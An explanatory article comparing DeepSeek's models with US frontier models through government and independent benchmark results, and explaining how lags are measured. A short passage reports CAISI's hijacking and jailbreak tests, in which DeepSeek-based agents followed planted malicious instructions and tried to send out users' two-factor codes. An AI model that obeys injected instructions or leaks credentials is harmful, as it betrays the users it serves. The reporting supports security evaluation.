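# How far DeepSeek's models trail US frontier models: government and independent measurements

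## What does it mean to say that DeepSeek is months behind?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that carry out long tasks autonomously. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager, founded it in Hangzhou in 2023. It became famous outside China in the winter of 2024–25 after releasing V3 and R1, two models that many people considered nearly equal to the best American ones. Since then, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, independent research groups and many commentators have tried to estimate how far DeepSeek's models trail. They usually express the gap as a length of time, but their estimates differ. For V4 Pro, released in April 2026, the estimates range from about two months to about eight.

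"Months behind" here means behind the frontier, the most capable AI models publicly released at a given date. A model can therefore be at the frontier in January and well short of it by December. The most important American companies for this comparison are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, and a comparison of public releases leaves those out.

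Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Two well-known benchmarks are GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software faults to repair. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Many benchmarks are public, so their tasks or answers can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. This is called contamination. Some testers guard against it with held-out benchmarks, whose tasks they do not publish.

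DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and run them. V4.1 Flash is free to download under a licence that allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Testers can run an open-weight model themselves, as CAISI did with V4 Pro on cloud processors it had set up (NIST, 2026, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). To test a closed model, they have to send questions to the company's servers and trust that the same model answers every time.

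Outsiders may not always have this access to DeepSeek's best models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that, under a policy dated December 2026, DeepSeek will withhold the weights of a model that reaches the world frontier in areas such as cyberattack or biological risk unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety.

R1 is a reasoning model, which means DeepSeek trained it to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Since V3.1, in August 2025, a single DeepSeek model has offered both a "thinking" mode and a quicker mode without the long reasoning, and V4 users can also choose among three levels of effort. A score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting. The setting also affects the cost of using the model, because companies charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short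 word or part of a longer one, and the intermediate reasoning counts as output. At its launch, V4.1 Flash cost $0.60 per million output tokens at quiet hours and twice that at busy ones. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it produces a great many tokens.

### Chips, and the department that measures

Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips, chiefly Nvidia's, to buyers in China, along with much of the machinery for making such chips. It widened the rules a year later and has both tightened and loosened them since. The argument for the rules is that training a frontier model and serving it to customers take very large numbers of these chips, so a country that is short of them should find it hard to keep up. Nobody outside the Chinese companies can directly observe how much the shortage has slowed them, but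 outsiders can observe the finished models. People therefore came to treat each DeepSeek release as a test of the policy, taking a model close to the frontier as evidence that the controls had failed and a model far behind it as evidence that they had worked. The figures may not show whether the controls worked, since chips are only one of the things that go into a model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, like others, has treated a test result as a verdict on a whole country. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, he said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. The department also administers the chip controls, so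 it both runs the policy and houses the people whose measurements others use to judge it.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up to test new AI models for dangers and write guidance on managing them. According to NIST, Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. The plan also gives it the broader task of assessing American and "adversary" AI systems, the spread of foreign AI, and the state of international competition.

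In the autumn of 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently because of an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" across the government. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's efforts to comply with the order. The evaluations of DeepSeek's V3.1 and V4 Pro carry the older name.

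The centre is small for the job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to two former officials, the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The story also reported that the centre no longer published its research, but NIST's list of the centre's publications now includes a draft guide open for comment until February 2027.

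The centre is also not neutral. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes work to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" as well as testing foreign models. That is a good reason to want measurements from elsewhere too, but it does not make the centre's numbers wrong. The centre publishes its results benchmark by benchmark, and because the weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can rerun the public tests on the same DeepSeek model.

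### Points and months

CAISI has measured how far DeepSeek trails American models both as a difference in scores and as a lag in time. In its 2025 evaluation, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. In its 2026 evaluation, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. Because these results are in different units, they don't show whether the gap grew or shrank between the two evaluations.

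The gap between two countries' models can be measured in points or in months. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 60 on a test in January, 70 in July and 80 the next January, when the follower's best model scores 70. The follower is then 10 points behind. It is also six months behind, because the leader's best model scored 70 in July.

Put more exactly, let L(t) be the leader's best score at date t, and F(t) the follower's. The score gap is L(t) − F(t), a comparison of two models on one day. The lag is the length of time τ for which L(t − τ) = F(t), and finding it takes the leader's whole record, with dates. The leader's speed links the two. If the leader has been gaining r points a month, then

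score gap = r × τ

In the example r is 10 points in six months, or about 1.7 a month, and six months of that makes 10 points.

The score gap can therefore change while the lag stays the same. If the follower keeps repeating the leader's scores six months late, it reaches 80 the following July.

| Date and circumstances | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second January | 80 | 70 | 10 points | 6 months |
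| Following July, if the leader has sped up | 95 | 80 | 15 points | 6 months |
| Following July, if the test is near its ceiling | 86 | 80 | 6 points | 6 months |

A commentator could write that the follower is losing ground in the second row and catching up in the third, even though the follower has done the same thing in both.

The situation in the third row is common because scores bunch together as models approach 100%. No model can score higher than that, and the last few questions left to solve tend to be either very hard or faulty. Each point also represents a larger improvement near the top. Going from 50% to 55% raises the odds of solving a task from 1 to about 1.2, while going from 90% to 95% more than doubles them, from 9 to 19.

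In CAISI's results for V4 Pro, the size of the gap depended heavily on the benchmark. V4 Pro trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 3 points (97% to 100%) on OTIS-AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, but by 34 points (44% to 78%) on PortBench, a held-out benchmark on which models rewrite programs in a different programming language. Some of that difference may be real, since DeepSeek could be weaker at long programming jobs than at mathematics. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small and much less capable OpenAI model, scored 90% on the mathematics problems, so by 2026 that test had little room left to separate good models from the best.

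A lag avoids part of this trouble, because it is in the same unit whatever the test and means something to a reader who has never heard of PortBench. But it has its own difficulties, the first being that companies release models in steps. Suppose the follower in the example had scored 72 instead of 70, a score no leading model ever got. Three analysts could get different lags from the same scores. One might match the follower to the nearest earlier model, which scored 70 in July, and report six months. Another might draw a straight line between the leader's scores, find that it passes 72 a little over a month after July, and report just under five months. A third might look for the leader's first model that was at least as good, which came out in the second January, and report a lag of zero. With a single test and a handful of models, the choice of method can affect the lag more than anything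 the follower did, so the more careful estimates combine many benchmarks and fit a trend through many models.

"Eight months behind" means that eight months ago, an American company had a model about as good as DeepSeek's is now. DeepSeek could take more or less time than that to match today's best American model, because it may improve more slowly or more quickly than the American companies did.

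Finally, a lag depends on the date it is measured. The usual figure is the lag on the day a model is released. The company's lag then grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, when the lag drops. DeepSeek released V3.2 at the start of December 2025 and V4 Pro late the following April. Between those releases its lag grew by almost five months, though nothing had gone wrong at the company. An estimate from March and one from May would differ for this reason alone.

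### DeepSeek's releases

The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). Four digits after a model's name give the month and day of an updated version, so R1-0528 is the 28 May version of R1. In the V4 family, Pro is the large model and Flash is the smaller, cheaper one.

| Model | Release date |
|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 |
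| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 |
| V4 Pro (preview) | 24 April 2026 |
| V4 Flash (preview) | 24 April 2026 |
| V4 Flash 0731 (official version) | 31 July 2026 |
| V4 Pro 0813 (official version) | 13 August 2026 |
| V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026 |
| V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October 2026 |

The table leaves out some interim and experimental versions: V3-0324 from March 2025, V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp from September 2025, and a V4 Flash with vision from August 2026. V4.1 Flash 1017 is the newest model. DeepSeek (2026) said a V4.1 Pro was coming when it announced the first V4.1 Flash in September, but it has not yet released the Pro.

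Of the two V4 Pro entries, the eight-month figure applies to the preview, which CAISI tested in April 2026. In August DeepSeek replaced the preview with the official version but kept the name customers use to call the model, "deepseek-v4-pro". A developer who ran the same test under that name in July and September would have tested two different models. NVIDIA, which also offers the official version, lists it separately as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813.

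Such updates can change a model substantially even when its size and design stay the same. The V4 Flash released on 31 July has the same architecture as the April preview. DeepSeek redid only the last stage of training, which teaches the model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. In DeepSeek's own tests, this raised the small model's performance on agent tasks far above that of the large model's preview.

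## How far behind were V3 and R1 when they were released?

V3 and R1 are now old models. When R1 came out in January 2025, the strongest model on sale was OpenAI's o1. It ranked first of 86 models at its release and now ranks 124th of 248, according to *o1*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's model catalogue. The early measurements of V3 and R1 are still useful because many people decided that winter that DeepSeek had caught up.

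V3 and R1 should be compared with different US models. V3 is a chat model that answers immediately, like GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's and Anthropic's main chat models in 2024. R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model as V3, is a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1.

### V3 and the chat models of 2024

DeepSeek published its own scores for V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It ran the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, through their makers' paid interfaces. All the figures are percentages except the Codeforces row, which gives the share of human competitors each model would beat.

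| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 23.6 | 20.3 | 51.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 |

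V3 was far ahead in mathematics and programming contests, partly because DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of an early R1. It trailed Claude by 6 points on science and 9 on software repair, and it came last on factual questions. DeepSeek left OpenAI's reasoning models out of this table, so someone who looked only at the table could conclude that V3 had no lag. DeepSeek said that V3 set a new best in mathematics only among models unlike o1. The full o1, released three weeks before V3, scored 79% on AIME 2024, twice V3's result.

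Contamination can also inflate a developer's own scores. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checked for it in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). It gave V3 the public GPQA-Diamond questions, a version that o1 had paraphrased, and 18 questions that the benchmark's creators had never published. A model that had memorised the public questions should do worse on the other two sets. V3 did about as well on the paraphrases and around 10% better on the unpublished questions, so there was no sign of memorisation, though 18 questions is a small sample. V3 also matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and beat GPT-4o in METR's runs, which suggests that DeepSeek had not overstated its model's performance much, at least on this benchmark.

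The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to date when V3 caught up with GPT-4o in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). It used four tests typical of the period: GSM8K (school arithmetic), HumanEval (short programs), TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge). It scaled the scores so that the period's best result on each test was 100, then averaged them. GPT-4o got 95.5 and V3 got 94.1. OpenAI had released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so by this measure V3 was about seven and a half months behind, within the range of seven to ten months that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave at the time.

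That date is fair for when DeepSeek matched GPT-4o, but it is a poor measure of how far V3 trailed the frontier, because the four tests were by then too easy to separate good models from the best. Cloutier and colleagues also left Anthropic's models out of this comparison and treated o1 as the start of a new era, to be scored on harder tests.

### R1 and the two versions of o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, the same day it published *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It released the full o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December and an updated version for developers on 17 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a little over four months behind if it was about as good as o1-preview, and six weeks behind if it was as good as the full o1, or five weeks counting from the developers' version.

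The scores below support both answers. DeepSeek reported the R1 scores in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI reported the scores for the two versions of o1 in *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024).

| Benchmark (%) | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.0 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH | 85.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
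| SWE-Bench Verified | 41.3 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |

R1 matched the full o1 in mathematics, a lag of under two months. It tied with o1-preview on MMLU, a lag of just over four months. It scored below even o1-preview on GPQA-Diamond, so its lag there was longer.

R1 also nearly matched o1 in competitive programming, with a Codeforces rating of 2029 to o1's 2061, and slightly beat it on LiveCodeBench, another programming test. R1 was clearly weaker on SimpleQA (30% to o1's 47%) and on Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages (53% to 62%).

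DeepSeek's researchers had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China, so they copied the scores that OpenAI had published. These comparisons were therefore not controlled, because each company had tested its own model in its own way. A lead of 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Verified means very little here, since the result depends heavily on the software that gives the model its task.

Outside tests matched some of DeepSeek's reported scores more closely than others. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis got 70.8% for R1 on GPQA-Diamond and 96.6% on MATH-500, both within a point of DeepSeek's figures, according to Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 (Jan ’25)*. On AIME 2024 it got only 68.3%, against DeepSeek's 79.8%, a difference of three or four answers on a 30-question exam. The lower score would put R1 clearly behind o1 instead of tied with it, if o1 matched its own reported score in the same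 test.

Contamination probably doesn't explain R1's results in mathematics. Guo and colleagues filtered test questions out of their training data, though they acknowledged the filter could miss paraphrases. They later tested R1 on an exam from AIME 2025, which students took in February, after R1's release. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15, compared with the 12.0 they report for o1.

R1 also did well with ordinary users. Visitors to Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, type a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. On 24 January, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in the ranking that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. Without that adjustment, it came third with 1,357 points, according to AI Code to Success's *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging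 OpenAI’s o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*.

Small differences in these ratings mean little. If one model is d points above another, voters should prefer it in a share of contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which uses figures from Stanford's AI Index, puts the best American model 103 points above the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 23 points above it in February 2025. Under the Elo formula, the American model's expected share of votes fell from 64% to 53%. By then, voters could barely tell the two apart in chat, but most of them were not asking for the sort of work on which R1 was weak.

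Two later measures that combine several tests put R1 a little behind o1. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* gives o1 a score of 141, the January R1 139 and the updated R1-0528 141, on a scale that draws on many benchmarks. SemiAnalysis found a larger gap. On its tests for the reasoning era, which include AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, R1 started 12.1 points behind, and R1-0528 closed the gap. Cloutier and colleagues put the time to catch up at eight and a half months, counting from the release of o1-preview. Counting from the full o1 would make it less than six.

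### V3 and R1 as agents

The tests so far mostly require a model to answer questions. METR tested whether a model could work alone at a computer, which means planning, running commands, reading the results and correcting its own mistakes. It evaluated V3 in February 2025 and R1 in March, without DeepSeek's involvement. It ran the models on another company's servers, partly to keep its tasks out of DeepSeek's training data.

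METR tested V3 on 83 tasks in cyberattack, AI research, general software engineering and the skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines. The shortest task took a person about 5 minutes and the longest about 8 hours. METR kept most of the tasks private, and had paid human experts to do nearly all of them and timed their work. Each model attempted almost every task at least five times, through a program that prompted it for possible commands, had it rate them and ran the one with the highest rating.

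METR reports the result as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction comes to one half. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work and not how long the model spends on it. Nor does it mean that the model is reliable up to that length. METR later put R1's 50% horizon at 27 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only about 4.

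V3's time horizon was about 30 minutes, well above GPT-4o's, level with that of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and below those of the October version and o1. METR put the best open-weight models six months behind the frontier on its tasks, which is consistent with V3 matching the June version of Claude.

R1 did hardly any better than V3. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), which used a revised set of 76 tasks, R1's horizon was about 35 minutes and V3's about 33. R1 was slightly ahead of o1-preview and far behind the October Claude. R1's small gain over V3 surprised METR, because in DeepSeek's own tests R1 had beaten V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, and because o1-preview had improved on GPT-4o by much more.

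This is probably because DeepSeek had trained R1 for other things. Guo and colleagues wrote that R1 could not use tools such as search engines. They had also done little reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on software engineering, because each attempt took so long to check. METR saw the consequences in its tests, where R1 sometimes wrote a command and then invented the output without waiting for the computer, and was bad at repairing its own faulty code.

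METR also ran both models on six problems from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks that it had given to 61 human experts. With 8 hours per problem, V3 did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. R1 reached the 28th percentile with 16 hours per problem, roughly equalling what o1 achieved in one hour. R1 was well below o1 and level with GPT-4o according to METR's summary, or slightly below GPT-4o according to its detailed results.

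METR concluded from the two sets of tasks that the best open-weight models matched the frontier of seven months earlier. It isn't clear exactly how METR arrived at seven months. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview on the general tasks, and o1-preview was only four months old when DeepSeek released R1 and not quite six months old when METR published. R1's weak result on RE-Bench, where it performed like a model from May 2024, presumably raised the estimate.

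In June 2025 METR tested the DeepSeek models again, on 131 of its longer tasks plus a set of very short ones. It published the new time horizons alongside those of the American models.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9 | 4–18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 18 | 9–35 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22 | 11–40 |
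| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 October 2024 | 29 | 13–58 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39 | 18–82 |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 18 | 9–35 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 27 | 14–51 |

V3 still matches the June Claude, so its lag stays at six months. R1 now falls between o1-preview and the October Claude, which makes its lag three to four months instead of seven. The intervals are very wide, however. R1's runs from 14 to 51 minutes, which covers every American model in the table from the June Claude to o1, so its lag could be anywhere from six weeks to seven months. The order of the models is somewhat more certain than the intervals suggest, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower all their scores together, but a difference of a month or two still means little.

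METR may also have underrated both models. It spent less than a week adapting its program to R1, and V3 improved a great deal when METR switched to a better program. METR thought some basic training in agent work could raise both models' scores significantly. But that training would make them better models than the ones DeepSeek released, and the October Claude didn't need it.

R1 did worse on later agent tests. The January version scored 6% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line jobs, and 11% on Tau2, which simulates customer service with tools, according to Artificial Analysis figures reproduced by Dataconomy. When CAISI tested R1 and its successors in 2025, it also found DeepSeek's widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work." That is an exaggeration, or at least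 hard to reconcile with their own firm's earlier data. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) reported in July that use of R1 and V3 through other companies' servers had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's release.

### Why people thought DeepSeek had caught up

In mathematics, R1 matched OpenAI's o1, which was only six weeks older and still the best model OpenAI sold. OpenAI had introduced o1 with results from mathematics and programming contests, so people judged its rivals the same way. In November 2024, before R1, DeepSeek released a preview that scored 52.5% on AIME against 44.6% for o1-preview, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article from that time. On that one test, DeepSeek had passed OpenAI's first reasoning model in about ten weeks.

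Early coverage relied largely on DeepSeek's own table. The Decoder reported that R1 matched OpenAI's models across major benchmarks, and illustrated the point with DeepSeek's chart. Another newsletter article, *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, counted R1 ahead of o1 on 5 of 11 measures, which left o1 ahead on the other 6. Lee (2025) instead tested the model himself in *I spent two days testing DeepSeek R1*, and judged it almost as good as o1 and much cheaper.

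The price made as much of an impression as the scores. Zhou and colleagues note that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, over 90% less than OpenAI charged for o1. DeepSeek also offered R1 in a free app that showed the model's reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden. *deepseek r1 0528 did not have a moment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this experience was new and spread quickly, and that people compared R1 with its rivals only on what it did well. Many also compared the computing cost of training V3 with the entire budgets of American companies, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

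DeepSeek had narrowed the gap quickly. METR pointed out that its previous generation, V2, released in May 2024, did worse on most benchmarks than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. That put V2 more than fourteen months behind. Seven months later, V3 had cut the lag to six or seven months, and R1 then cut it further on some tests. Someone who remembered V2 could easily mistake this fast progress for having caught up.

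OpenAI had already announced its next model, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), OpenAI said o3 solved 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark on which the previous record was about 2%. But OpenAI did not release o3 until 16 April 2025, so in January the public could compare R1 only with o1.

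## What did the US government's 2025 evaluation find?

After the January comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and DeepSeek released V3.1 two weeks later. On 30 September, CAISI published a 69-page report comparing American and Chinese models. It was the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models published by a government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

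CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against four American models. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 represented the frontier. CAISI used GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, to compare costs, and found it 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 for similar results. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the closest American equivalent to DeepSeek's models because it is also open-weight.

The evaluation used 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance, and the rest covered topics such as security and censorship. According to NIST, some of the 19 were well-known public tests, and CAISI had built others with universities and other federal agencies.

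Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, explains that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service. The results therefore apply to the downloadable models, without any filters DeepSeek adds on its servers.

A tester who hosts a model can also set it up badly and get scores that are too low. CAISI's results on short questions show little sign of this. It measured R1 at 72.6% on GPQA, about a point higher than DeepSeek had reported. The evidence is less clear for long tasks. Ticong mentions a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 64,000 tokens, but DeepSeek built V3.1 to handle 128,000. If CAISI used the smaller window in its agent tests, V3.1 may have failed some long tasks that it could otherwise have finished.

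### The scores

CAISI reprinted the results of eight benchmarks in December 2025, on a page about another Chinese model. All figures are percentages of tasks solved, and the last column gives the gap in percentage points between V3.1 and the best American model in that row.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
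| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 11.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 1.2 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 5.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 7.6 |
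| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 5.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 14.3 |

V3.1 nearly matched the best American models on MMLU-Pro but was very far behind them in cybersecurity. Each MMLU-Pro question needs a single answer, while the cyber tests require a model to work as an agent. METR had found R1 weak at agentic work in the spring, and the newer V3.1 was still weak at it.

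V3.1's position in software engineering is harder to judge. NIST found the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1. That percentage is relative to V3.1's score. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 66.7 and V3.1 scored 54.8, a gap of 11.9 points, or 22%. On the two cyber tests, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives the range in the full report as 20% to 80%, so NIST quoted the low end in its summary.

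GPT-5 solved 18% more of the OTIS-AIME problems than V3.1, a wider gap in percentage points than on SWE-Bench Verified. Odds allow a fairer comparison between tests of different difficulty. The best American model's odds of solving a task were 4.2 times V3.1's on Cybench, 3.5 times on CVE-Bench and 3.3 times on OTIS-AIME, but only 1.7 times on SWE-Bench Verified, about the same as on GPQA. These eight tests therefore show a very large gap in cybersecurity, a large one on one of the two mathematics tests, and a moderate one in software repair. CAISI also used a second software test, Breakpoint, on which the gap may have been wider.

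The comparison also slightly favours the American side, because it sets DeepSeek's model against whichever US model scored best in each row. GPT-5 led in five rows and Opus 4 in three. Against GPT-5 alone, V3.1's deficit on SWE-Bench Verified falls from 11.9 points to 8.2. Using the best US score in each row is still a reasonable way to define the frontier, since a customer can pick whichever model suits the job.

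Chance matters too, especially on the smaller tests. If a model's true success rate is p and it tries each of n tasks once, its score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

V3.1's score has a standard error of about 2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, but nearly 8 on the 40 tasks of Cybench. Attempting each task several times would reduce the error somewhat. On Cybench, V3.1's 7-point deficit to Opus 4 could easily be due to chance, but its deficit of over 33 points to GPT-5 is much too large for chance to explain.

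### Seven months of progress

DeepSeek's models improved most on the tasks where they had scored lowest. Between R1 in January and V3.1 in August, their score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 25.4 to 54.8 and their score on Cybench from 16.7 to 40.0. Their MMLU-Pro score rose by only 1.5 points, and their MMMLU score fell slightly. Most of the gain on the agent tests came with R1-0528, the May update. V3.1 then added 10 points in software repair but scored slightly lower than R1-0528 on GPQA and SMT 2025.

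The jump in software repair is partly due to how CAISI ran the test. DeepSeek reported a score of 49.2 for R1 on SWE-Bench Verified, nearly twice CAISI's. DeepSeek claimed 66 for V3.1, which the blogger thezvi wrote in *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment* "would be very strong" if true. CAISI measured 11 points less. DeepSeek's figures show a gain of about 17 points in seven months, while CAISI's show a gain of about 29.

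Daily Security Review reports that CAISI attributed such discrepancies to randomness and differences in agent software, tools and token budgets. In its 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro, NIST added that CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which would affect American models as well. CAISI's setup probably lowered R1's score the most, because DeepSeek had tested R1 with software that leads a model through a fixed series of steps, and R1 had little training for anything more open-ended. Some of the 29 points therefore reflect DeepSeek training its models to work as agents, which is real progress but doesn't mean their programming improved by the full 29 points.

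CAISI's scores can't show how much of the American lead DeepSeek had made up in that time, because the only American models CAISI ran were released between May and August. To measure that, CAISI would also have needed to run o1 and the other American models of January through the same tests.

### A gap without a length of time

For the same reason, the scores don't show how many months DeepSeek's models were behind. NIST's summary of the evaluation gives no figure in months, and none appears in the press coverage of the full report. CAISI published its estimate of eight months the following spring with its evaluation of V4 Pro, for which it had tested many more models.

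The release dates set a minimum lag on some tests. Opus 4 was three months old when DeepSeek released V3.1, and it beat V3.1 by 30 points on CVE-Bench and 12 on SWE-Bench Verified. American companies had therefore reached V3.1's level on those two tests at least three months before DeepSeek did, and possibly much earlier. In mathematics and science, V3.1 beat Opus 4, and GPT-5, then two weeks old, was the only American model in the reprinted table that beat V3.1. The lag in those subjects may have been longer than two weeks, because CAISI left out o3, which was four months old by then and strong in both.

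### Security and censorship

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse. In its hijacking tests, an agent working for a user reads material containing planted malicious instructions. According to NIST, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow those instructions. R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models, as Ticong reports. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the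 American models.

The security results don't measure a lag in capability, although NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models "lag behind" in both security and performance. They mostly depend on what a developer has trained a model to refuse, which the developer can change without making the model any better at mathematics or programming. A less capable model can even look safer in a hijacking test, because it is more likely to fail at carrying out the attack. Censorship has even less to do with being behind, since DeepSeek works under Chinese law and the American models that preceded GPT-5 did not repeat the Chinese Communist Party's views.

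People in Washington nevertheless paid at least as much attention to these findings as to the scores. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies described the models as "like Huawei on steroids" and said they were easy to subvert and spreading fast.

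### Was DeepSeek "trailing far behind"?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was a little more specific on X than in his official statement, writing that DeepSeek "lags far behind, especially in cyber and software engineering" (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, 2025).

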